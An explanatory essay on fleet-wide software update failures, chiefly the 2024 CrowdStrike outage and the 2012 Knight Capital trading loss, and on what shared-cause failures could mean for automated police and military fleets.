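# Faulty software updates that hit whole fleets, and what they suggest about automated police and armies

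## What a fleet, an update channel and a common-mode failure are

A fleet is a set of machines that run the same software under one operator or supplier, such as a hospital's laptops or a city's driverless taxis. When several units fail together because they share a cause, engineers call it a common-mode or common-cause failure. For example, a blown fuse stops every electric clock on its circuit. Software makes such failures easy to produce because every machine carries a copy of the same mistake. In July 2024, one bad update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. An automated security force would consist of police or military units, such as drones and ground robots, controlled largely by software. If all of them got that software from one source, could they fail in the same way, and whom would the failure harm?

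People in armies and police forces mostly go wrong one at a time. One soldier misreads a map or refuses an order, and the soldier beside him usually does neither. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he told the army's special warfare commander to break down doors at the National Assembly and drag out the people inside, and the head of the national police ordered a complete blockade. Some soldiers broke windows and got into the main building. Some lawmakers climbed the wall, and the Assembly quickly voted to demand an end to martial law. South Korea's Constitutional Court, in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police officers who carried out their duties only passively. The court did not say how much of the passivity came from conscience and how much from confusion. Soldiers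 are not independent of one another, since they share orders, training and rumours. But each of them could decide to some extent how hard to push, whereas a thousand robots running one program would not make a thousand separate judgments.

### How an update travels

An update channel is the route by which one supplier sends new code, settings or data to every unit in a fleet. An over-the-air update is one that arrives by radio or internet, without anyone having to handle the machine. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2021) wrote *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It lays out the steps of an update for small connected devices, but nothing in the design limits it to small machines.

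The supplier's programmers write the new version and test it. They package it with a manifest, a short file that records who made the software, which models it suits and where it falls in the sequence of versions, and sign the manifest with a cryptographic key. In this design they can send the package only to the fleet's operator, who decides when to release it from a server. Each unit either checks for updates at intervals or receives a notice from the operator's system, which is quicker. The unit downloads and checks the manifest, then fetches the software, writes it to storage and restarts. A small program called the bootloader verifies the new software again and runs it. The operator can see which units have the update and which are still waiting.

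Each unit checks whether an approved author signed the update, whether it was altered on the way, whether it fits this model and whether it is newer than the installed version. None of these checks tests whether the software works, so a faulty update with the right signature passes them all on every unit. Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", meaning that someone far away runs a program of their choosing on the machine, with permission. They have attackers in mind, but the description also fits an honest mistake.

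Updates sometimes fail, so the design needs a way to undo them. Rollback means returning units to an earlier software version, as when someone reinstalls last month's version of an app because the new one drains the phone's battery. According to Moran and colleagues, a unit can recover from software that will not run only if it has a valid copy in storage or can obtain one. A unit that has no spare copy and crashes before it reaches the network needs a visit from a person. Units should also refuse old versions that arrive through the update channel, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall software with a known security hole. A supplier that wants to roll back its fleet may therefore have to reissue the old software under a new version number.

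To catch faults early, a supplier can use a staged rollout, sending an update to a few units first and to the rest only if those work properly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre, recommends this practice in *Safe Software Deployment* (2024). The supplier's own staff use the new version first where that makes sense, then a small group of customers, then gradually everyone else, with a way to stop the rollout in an emergency. A staged rollout takes longer, though, and a fix for a security hole may not be able to wait. CISA leaves the speed to each supplier's judgment of the risk.

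### Code, settings and data

An update channel can carry code, settings and data. In a patrol drone, the code steers the aircraft and interprets its camera images. The settings select among things the code can already do, such as how close to a crowd the drone may fly. The data is what the code works on, such as a map or a list of number plates to look for. A change to any of the three can change what the drone does. CISA wants suppliers to put code and configuration changes through the same phases. In practice, data is often sent out faster, because a list of this morning's threats is of little use next week.

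The fast lane matters because software can contain latent defects, which are faults that do nothing until some event or input, called the trigger, sets them off. If a spare tyre has gone flat in the boot, the flat tyre is the latent defect, and the puncture that sends the driver to fetch it is the trigger.

Google's cloud services failed worldwide on 12 June 2025 after a defect and its trigger had arrived separately. According to the company's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, engineers had released new code region by region in a staged rollout. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change came in, and none came in during the rollout. Then, at about 10:45 am Pacific time, Google added a policy record that contained blank fields by mistake. Its databases copied the record around the world within seconds. The code could not handle blank fields, so the program crashed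 and restarted repeatedly in every region. Google's remedy was a feature flag, a switch that lets a supplier turn on a new function for a few users at a time. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* includes the company's statement that it would have caught the fault in staging if it had used one. It might have, if someone had tested the code with a blank field at that stage.

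More testing helps only up to a point. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance on digital controls in nuclear plants, that hidden defects can survive development and testing. It says that nobody can test such systems fully or know all the ways they might fail, except for a few relatively simple designs.

### Stopping, and doing the wrong thing

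An omission failure occurs when a unit stops doing its job, such as a sprinkler that stays dry during a fire. In a commission failure, the unit keeps working but does the wrong thing, as when a sprinkler drenches an office where nothing is burning. The NRC makes the same distinction for reactors, between the loss of a safety function and a "spurious operation", in which equipment acts without a valid demand.

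One fault can make some machines stop and others keep running with wrong results, as Cloudflare (2025) reported of its failure on 18 November 2025. The company carries and filters traffic for other people's websites. Every few minutes it sends its whole network a new file of "features", the traits a machine-learning model uses to estimate whether a request comes from a person or an automated program (a bot). A change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries, which pushed it over the receiving software's limit of 200 features. That limit had seemed ample when about 60 were in use. Machines with the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software returned error pages, while those with the older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. The harm from the wrong score depended on how customers used it. Those who had set their sites to block bots would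 have turned away large numbers of real people without seeing an error, and those who did not use the score noticed nothing.

The length of a failure also matters. Exposure time is the time between a fault taking effect and someone stopping or repairing the last affected unit. Cloudflare logged its first customer errors at 11:28 and full recovery at 17:06, an exposure time of five hours and 38 minutes, although a good file had ended the worst of the failure by 14:30. Some of the delay came from a precaution. Engineers were changing the database gradually, so for a while only some parts of it produced bad files, and the network could recover or fail again every five minutes. The team at first mistook this for an attack.

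Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a longer failure that October, triggered purely by timing. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that several copies of one program keep the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database service up to date, so that losing one copy does no harm. One copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. A faster copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the service's main address in the region blank. Customers could not make new connections to DynamoDB for just under three hours. By then other services had built up backlogs, and AWS says the whole event lasted more than fourteen hours. Operators restored the last stranded database clusters after 28 hours. The exposure time therefore depends on which units are counted.

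### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 units, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. The average is 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 failures a day, whatever makes the units fail. A fleet with many small problems can therefore have the same average as a fleet with one enormous problem.

Independent and common-mode failures can have the same daily average but differ in their spread around it. Suppose a fleet has *n* = 10,000 units, each with a daily failure chance of *p* = 0.001, so an average of 10 fail per day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far a typical day strays from the average) is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), or about 3, and most days bring between 7 and 13 failures. If a single shared cause accounts for all the risk, either every unit fails on a given day or none does, and the standard deviation is *n*√(*p*(1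 − *p*)), or about 316.

| 10,000 units, each with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of failure | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 316 |
| Days with no failures | about 1 in 22,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Days on which all 10,000 fail | effectively never | 1 in 1,000 |

An operator can plan for units that fail independently. With 25 spares in the depot, the fleet would run short on about one day in 150 years. If a shared cause disables every unit, 25 spares are useless, and so are 10,000 if they run the same program. A trial can also miss a shared fault. Over a hundred days, the independent fleet would show about a thousand failures, so the problem would be obvious. The fleet with the shared fault would have a nine in ten chance of showing none, but about a 31% chance of losing every unit at least once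 in its first year.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small shared risk can make a whole fleet fail at once. If a tenth of each unit's risk comes from a shared cause and the rest from independent causes, the average is still 10 failures a day, but all 10,000 units fail together on one day in 10,000, or roughly once in 27 years. The standard deviation is about 100, some thirty times the figure for independent units.

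The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to get for software. The NRC considers traditional design analysis unable to predict how likely these failures are, and has reactor designers work out the consequences instead. It counts identical copies of software among the conditions that leave a plant's backup systems open to a shared failure. The traditional defence is diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways. American rules require a reactor to have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, each based on different design principles. A police force that buys all its drones and their software from one company has no such second system, unless it keeps human officers who can take over.

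### Two readings of a fleet-wide failure

People could draw opposite conclusions from the possibility that a whole armed fleet might fail at once. One is that it limits a tyrant's power. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines so that nobody can refuse him depends on one program and one update channel, and the force may stop working on the day he needs it. The other is that it endangers civilians, because a bad update could make every unit among them attack within the same hour, with no reluctant conscripts who might hold back. The first conclusion mostly concerns omission failures, where machines don't act when they should, and the second mostly concerns commission failures, where they act when they shouldn't. But a police force that stops everywhere at once also leaves people without protection.

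## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. Customers install a program called the sensor on each laptop and server, and CrowdStrike updates the sensors over the internet. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including computers in airports, hospitals and police stations. This was an omission failure, because the machines stopped working.

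Most of what is known about the fault comes from CrowdStrike itself. The company published *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) five days after the crash and a fuller account, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), on 6 August. CrowdStrike had reasons to present itself well, but the fuller account includes the memory contents of a crashed machine, which outsiders could compare with those of their own machines, and it builds on a crash analysis that Microsoft had already published.

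### Slow updates and fast ones

CrowdStrike updates its sensors either by releasing new versions of the sensor program, which contain code, or by sending out small files of detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content. These files list patterns of suspicious behaviour for the existing code to look for.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of the program gradually. It tests them, runs them on its own computers, gives them to early adopters and then offers them to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also puts every version for Windows through a Microsoft certification programme called Windows Hardware Quality Labs.

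CrowdStrike released the rule files much faster. It classed them as configuration data, so they did not go through certification. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and the company then sent it to every customer at once. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, told a congressional hearing in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates every day (House Homeland Security Committee, *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing*, 2024). That is roughly 4,000 a year.

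In the design Moran and colleagues describe, the fleet's operator decides when to release an update. CrowdStrike's customers had that control over new versions of the program but not over the rule files. A hospital could stay on an older version as a precaution and still receive the latest rule files.

### A list of 21 fields and a supply of 20

The rule files work like completed search forms. Each blank form, which CrowdStrike calls a template type, is part of the sensor's code. Engineers fill in its fields with the patterns they want to find and send out the completed form, called a template instance, in a file.

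On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11, which included a new template type for catching attacks that misuse named pipes, the channels that programs on a Windows computer use to pass data to one another. The template type's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that collected the matching information from the computer supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm for months because nobody used the 21st field. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard there, a pattern that matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up a 21st value. The template type passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike sent out the first real file the same day. Three more template instances followed between 8 and 24 April. None of them used the 21st field, and all worked.

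On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more, and one of these had a real pattern in the 21st field. The Content Validator should have stopped it, but the file passed because the validator compared it with the definition, which listed 21 fields, instead of the code, which supplied 20 values.

Each sensor loaded the new file. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and picked up whatever lay next in memory. It treated that value as the address of a piece of text. The address passed the code's check for blank values, so the sensor tried to read from a place in memory that didn't exist.

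A bad read in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can watch the whole system and is harder for malware to switch off. A bad read there crashes the entire computer.

By then the latent defect had been on customers' machines for up to 142 days. The staged rollout of version 7.11 had not exposed it because nothing triggered it, and Google's faulty code got through a staged rollout the following year for the same reason. CrowdStrike said it released the July file without a further trial because of the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier files. That success was weak evidence, because the earlier files had only tested the first 20 fields.

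Certification would probably have missed the fault too. CrowdStrike tests a sensor for certification with the rule files current at the time, and until July none of those files used the 21st field. The certificate therefore covered how the program behaved with past files, but the company was sending new ones up to a dozen times a day.

A staged rollout of the rule file itself would almost certainly have caught the fault. The file would have crashed the first small group of machines almost at once, and engineers could have stopped the rollout.

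### Seventy-eight minutes, then eleven days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. It reached only Windows machines that had version 7.11 or later and were online during that window. Mac and Linux machines were not affected.

TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* quotes Microsoft's estimate, made the next day, that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. If so, an average of about 109,000 machines a minute received it. The share was small, but CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that other people depend on. The written *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) reports that 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 of the 50 US states were customers.

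Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did little for machines that had already crashed. The sensor saves its rule files to disk, and its kernel driver loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early. An affected machine would restart, load the same bad file and crash again, typically before it could download the replacement. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that someone had to get to each computer and repair it by hand. Delta Air Lines said it had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* (2025).

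On 20 July Microsoft released a tool that let IT staff start a crashed machine from a USB stick and repair it, SecurityWeek reported. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. On 24 July the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97 percent of the level before the update, and on 29 July it was about 99 percent, according to the company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

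CrowdStrike based those percentages on all its Windows sensors, including any that had never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in use could have been lower. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* mistook the 97 percent for the share of affected devices that were working again. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so at 99 percent the company could no longer distinguish the last broken machines from ordinary variation.

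By CrowdStrike's own measure, the exposure time was nearly eleven days, for a file that was available for 78 minutes. Some customers recovered much faster, but others needed weeks, according to ITPro. The state of Oklahoma had restored 819 servers and fixed 10,000 other machines by the end of the first week, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*.

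### Airlines and hospitals

Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. Those figures must cover only the start of the disruption, because Delta says it cancelled more than 7,000 flights and lost about $500 million, as Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports.

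Estimates of the total cost depend on what people count. The Center for Internet Security cites $700 million for repairs alone, based on an average of $82.50 for each of the 8.5 million machines. ITPro gives an estimate of $5.4 billion for the cost to affected companies.

Hospitals are the best-measured case, because Tully and colleagues were already scanning hospital networks for signs of ransomware when the outage began. Every three hours, their software checked which of the hospitals' internet addresses responded. It also tested the connections that outside programs use to reach patient records. Right after the update, they detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data, or 34 percent. The record connections failed 128 times on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six times a day over the previous two weeks.

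The researchers then tried to identify what each of the 1,098 disrupted services did. They judged that 239 of them, about 22 percent, dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring, medical scans and staff access to health records. Another 169 supported hospital operations such as staff rotas. More than half were either irrelevant to care or services the researchers could not identify. Of the outages they timed through the address scans, 58 percent ended within six hours and about 8 percent lasted more than 48 hours.

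These figures cover computer failures, and the study did not count patients who came to harm. The researchers looked only from outside, at hospitals that use one brand of record system, and could not see whether doctors and nurses had worked around the problem. Computers can also drop off the internet for other reasons, but failures jumped from six a day to 128, so other causes are unlikely to explain most of the disruption.

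### Emergency calls and police

Police forces and emergency call centres also ran CrowdStrike's software, and their experience is the closest in this case to what a faulty update might do to an automated security force. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes two levels of failure at US 911 emergency call centres. In some places calls still came in but the dispatch computers were down, while in others people could not reliably get through.

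Phoenix was in the first group. According to *9-1-1 dispatch centers in Ariz., Alaska disrupted by global IT outage*, operators there used pen and paper to send out officers and ambulances, and did not get their system back until shortly before 8 a.m. In Portland, Oregon, the mayor declared an emergency at 3 a.m., although the City of Portland says people could call 911 throughout and dispatch computers were working again by 6 a.m. Denver7 reported that police in Aurora, Colorado, lost their dispatch computers for about three and a half hours and the sheriff's office in Boulder lost its computers for about two, and that both dispatched by hand.

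The outage was worse in Alaska. State troopers run dispatch centres in Fairbanks, Wasilla and Soldotna, and the 911 outage began in all three at around 9 p.m. local time, about 50 minutes after CrowdStrike released the file. Troopers said the system was down, at least intermittently in places, for about seven hours, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *International tech outage ripples into Alaska's 911, airport, hospital and court systems* (2024). If only one centre had failed, the others might have covered for it. Police in Wasilla asked people to stop making test calls to 911, which were overwhelming dispatchers.

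In Columbus, Ohio, the outage also left police unable to look up law enforcement records or number plates from their cars, and firefighters could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles. In New York, police relied on their radios because the outage had disabled department phones and many desktop functions, and the fire department did the same, according to Firehouse's *Massive Global Technolgy Outage Disrupts 9-1-1 Service, Grounds Flights*.

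The outage also affected federal agencies, including the communications regulator, the Social Security Administration, the border agency and CISA, which recommends staged rollouts to software suppliers. At the hearing, Representative Andrew Garbarino asked whether government customers received different updates from commercial ones. Meyers replied that the file would have affected any Windows machine that had the right version of the sensor and was online at the time.

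The Congressional Research Service contrasts the outage with a failure of AT&T's mobile network that February, which also began with a faulty update and affected public safety. AT&T broke its own network, whereas CrowdStrike broke its customers' computers. A police chief in Columbus, for example, had no part in the decision to send the file and could not refuse it.

None of these accounts gives a figure for people hurt because help came late. Most of the police and fire services coped by using telephones, radios, paper and their own staff, none of which depended on CrowdStrike. Officers who lost their computers could still work. In an automated security force, a similar outage would disable the officers themselves, so dispatchers working on paper would have nobody to send.

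### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike repaired the specific fault within weeks. On 25 July it added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It also corrected the number of values supplied from 20 to 21, and it planned to have both fixes available for all affected versions by 9 August. From 27 July its tools compared the number of values supplied with the number expected whenever engineers built a new sensor. The company changed its tests to put a real pattern in every field and began testing every new template instance. Previously it had stress-tested only one instance of each type.

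Those measures guard against a repeat of the same mistake, while two others would limit the damage from an unforeseen one. CrowdStrike now sends out each rule file in a staged rollout. Customers can also choose to take the files early, at general release, later or not at all, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* explains. Meyers pointed out that waiting leaves a customer's defences without the latest information about threats. In September 2024 the company was still releasing 10 to 12 updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

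Lawmakers also asked why the sensor had to run in the kernel. Meyers answered that the kernel gives the best view of an attack and the best protection against an intruder who tries to disable the software. Microsoft has nevertheless spent two years building an alternative. In November 2024 it announced that its security partners would have to release all product updates gradually, and promised a tool for repairing machines remotely after a widespread fault (Microsoft, 2024). In June 2025 it said that a small set of partners would get a private preview of a system for running security software outside the kernel, as ordinary apps do (Microsoft, *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

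That system became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, and Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes it as reducing reliance on the kernel. CrowdStrike is among the companies that worked on it, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). But the switch will take time. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains that the first version covers four kinds of activity and that security companies will not all abandon their kernel drivers at once.

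If security software runs outside the kernel, a bad file should crash one program and leave the computer running. This does not prevent commission failures, because the software can still apply the wrong rules. CrowdStrike's rule files can make a sensor block activity as well as report it, so a badly written one could block legitimate work on every machine without crashing any of them. The company says its staged rollout should now catch problems such as a surge of false alarms. In a sense, customers were lucky that the July file caused crashes, because nobody could overlook them.

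### Who paid

CrowdStrike's share price fell 32 percent over the next 11 days, which wiped out $25 billion of market value. Its shareholders sued, claiming that the company had concealed how poorly it tested its software. They cited former employees who said it had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". In January 2026 the federal judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, though he allowed them to try again. According to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, he held that mismanagement alone did not support such a claim. The ruling did not settle whether the testing was good enough. CrowdStrike's own account describes a good deal of testing, but none of it used the field that led to the crash.

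People with less direct ties to CrowdStrike have found it harder to recover anything from it. Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike, but Pitman dismissed their case in June 2025, ruling that the federal law deregulating airlines overrode their claims, and they have appealed. Some passengers are suing Delta instead, and a judge let part of that case proceed in January 2026, as Caulder (2026) reported in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*. United Airlines is in a dispute with its insurer, which says it owes nothing because others have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

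Delta's own lawsuit against CrowdStrike has gone furthest. In May 2025 a Georgia state judge let the airline pursue most of its claims, including gross negligence and computer trespass, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* (2025). Because trespass depends on permission, the court may have to decide what customers agree to when they accept automatic updates. CrowdStrike's lawyer has put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), while Delta says it lost $500 million. The case was still pending in January 2026.

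## The Knight Capital trading loss of August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroking firm in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012 one of its systems began buying and selling shares that no customer wanted, costing the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, this was a commission failure, because the computers kept working but made unwanted trades. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has used it as an analogy for autonomous weapons.

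*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, is the best account of the loss. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them. But the findings contradict the usual story and are far more detailed than anything Knight published.

Knight's loss is usually blamed on faulty new software that ran out of control once installed. Knight Capital (2012) encouraged this explanation the next day, when it linked the trouble to its "installation of trading software" and added that it had since removed the software. The New York Times repeated the explanation that day in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012). *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) still places the error in the new software, although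 it adds that the error activated old code.

According to the SEC, Knight meant to install new software on eight servers. The seven that received it handled their orders correctly, but the eighth never received it and ran code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

### Old code and a reused flag

The system at fault, SMARS, was an order router, which finds places to carry out customers' orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, Knight's other systems passed SMARS one "parent" order. SMARS then sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought all 1,000.

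SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which also sent out child orders. A counter added up the shares bought so far and stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter earlier in SMARS's sequence of steps, so nothing would stop Power Peg if it ran again. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, and the defect stayed on the servers for seven years.

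The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to offer small investors better prices, on 1 August 2012. Regulators had approved it only a month before (Gandel, 2012, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*). Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Orders for the scheme would carry a flag, a yes-or-no setting that started the new code when set to "yes". Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once started Power Peg. That would have done no harm if the new code had replaced the old code on every server, as Knight intended.

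Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers each day. One technician did not copy it to the eighth server, and no second technician checked the work. The group that ran SMARS had no written procedure requiring a check, although other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code. The papers *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attribute the error to an installation script that failed silently. The SEC mentions the technician's mistake but no script.

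On the morning of 1 August, orders with the flag set to "yes" reached all eight servers. The flag started the new code on seven of them, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which rapidly sent out child orders and kept sending them after the customers' parent orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

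### Four million trades from 212 orders

Power Peg processed only 212 customer orders, all small. From these, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per order. It made about 1,500 trades a second and traded more than 397 million shares. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74 companies, and would have to buy them back.

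At any moment a share has a price at which people will sell and a slightly lower one at which people will buy. Nanex, a market data company, studied trading in shares of the energy company Exelon and concluded that Knight's computers seemed to be buying at the higher price and almost immediately selling at the lower one, about 40 times a second, according to the International Business Times. Nanex inferred this from public trading records. Knight would have lost a little on each pair of trades. According to Popper, Knight lost more at the end, because its buying had pushed up the prices of many stocks and it then had to sell them for less.

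Knight first put its loss at $440 million, a figure that many accounts still use. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital (2012) raised this to $461.1 million, which included later costs related to the failure. Its revenue for the whole second quarter had been $289 million.

The trades also changed prices for everyone else. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of the trading and helped move the price by more than 5 percent. In 37 of these, it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). The SEC found that some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

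The exchange cancelled only the few trades that were at least 30 percent away from the price at the start of trading, which affected six of the 140 stocks it reviewed, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*. Knight said the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients, but its statement did not cover other people trading the same stocks that morning.

### Why it took 45 minutes to stop

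Knight received its first warning at about 8:01 am, when an internal system began sending automatic e-mails in response to customer orders for the new scheme that were meant for early trading. The e-mails named SMARS and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC says the e-mails gave Knight a chance to find and fix the fault before the market opened, but a reader would have had to recognise the name of a function that the firm had abandoned in 2003.

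Once trading began, no automatic limit stopped the orders. SMARS did not compare the orders it sent with those it received, a check that would have shown thousands leaving for each one that arrived. Knight limited order prices to within 9.5 percent of the market price, but this limit did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the opening and intended them for the opening auction.

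Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order piled up in a holding account called the 33 Account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block new orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight knew how to build automatic cut-offs, because one of its trading groups had them for some of its strategies.

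That left people to notice the problem and act. Senior staff saw a large volume of trades building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning.

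Duncan Niederauer, the chief executive of the NYSE, said the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*). In the third minute, trading on the exchange was more than double its recent average. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), reported that exchange officials called at about 9:35 and had to call several times, while Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to work out which system was responsible. Bloomberg News' sources said that staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause.

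Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS from the market and looking for the cause afterwards. That would have been disruptive, since SMARS normally handled at least 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. The firm had no procedure for such an emergency, and the SEC said Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Instead, they tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading.

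Accounts differ on how the failure ended. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) says that Knight disabled the program by 10:15. The Journal's unnamed sources said that the exchange decided to shut the firm off. The SEC says only that Knight stopped sending the orders.

The exposure lasted about 45 minutes, compared with nearly eleven days for the CrowdStrike outage, but the loss grew by about $10 million for every minute the system stayed connected. Disconnecting the system did not undo the damage, because Knight still owned the shares and had to get rid of them.

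### The rollback that spread the fault

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This was an understandable guess, since the firm had just installed that code. But removing it left those servers with the old Power Peg code, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so the seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

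Knight had one faulty server out of eight until its attempted repair, a rollback of the new code, turned this into a common-mode failure. The SEC does not say when Knight removed the code or how much of the loss came afterwards, so its findings do not show how much the rollback cost. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading on the exchange peaked at 9:58 at six times its normal volume. The rollback may have contributed to that peak, but so may other firms' computers, which Fortune says joined in when they detected the surge.

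Engineers who roll back an update assume that the old version is still safe because it was safe before. Knight's old version had been safe only because no orders carried the flag. By 1 August orders did carry it, and the technicians removed the new code, which handled those orders safely, and restored the old code while flagged orders kept arriving. They could have stopped the fault by blocking flagged orders, installing the new code on the eighth server or switching that server off. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 2024, by contrast, it removed the trigger, so no more machines received the file.

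People still recommend rollback as a lesson of this case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) correctly describes the missed server and the reused flag, but includes "automated rollback" among its controls. Automatically restoring the previous code could have repeated the mistake Knight's technicians made, only faster. Rollback would have helped only if it had also withdrawn the flag.

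### Old and new versions side by side

Knight installed the code in stages, but this did not expose the fault because, as with the Google and CrowdStrike faults, the trigger came later. The eighth server behaved like the others until the scheme opened, when flagged orders reached all the servers on the same morning. Sending each server one trial order with the flag set would probably have exposed the fault. The SEC thought that having a second person check the installation could have prevented it.

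During a staged rollout, units also run different versions for a while. This is usually harmless, but it becomes dangerous if someone sends every unit an instruction that only the new version interprets correctly. Knight did this by accident because it believed all eight servers ran the same version. A supplier could do the same by turning on a new setting across its fleet before the last few units have updated.

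*Miscomputation in software* (2017) describes a safer design, using the example of Erlang, a programming language for telephone systems and other services that engineers update while they are running. Instead of reusing an old flag, programmers would create a new kind of message. A server with outdated software would crash on receiving one, and a supervising program would restart it while the updated servers carried on. This turns a commission failure, in which a server does the wrong thing, into an omission failure, in which it does nothing. Even if all eight servers had missed the update and crashed, Knight would probably have lost far less than it did from one server trading out of control.

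Spare machines do not help in the same way when a machine does the wrong thing as when it stops working. The other seven servers could presumably have taken over the eighth's work if it had crashed, but they could do nothing about the orders it was sending.

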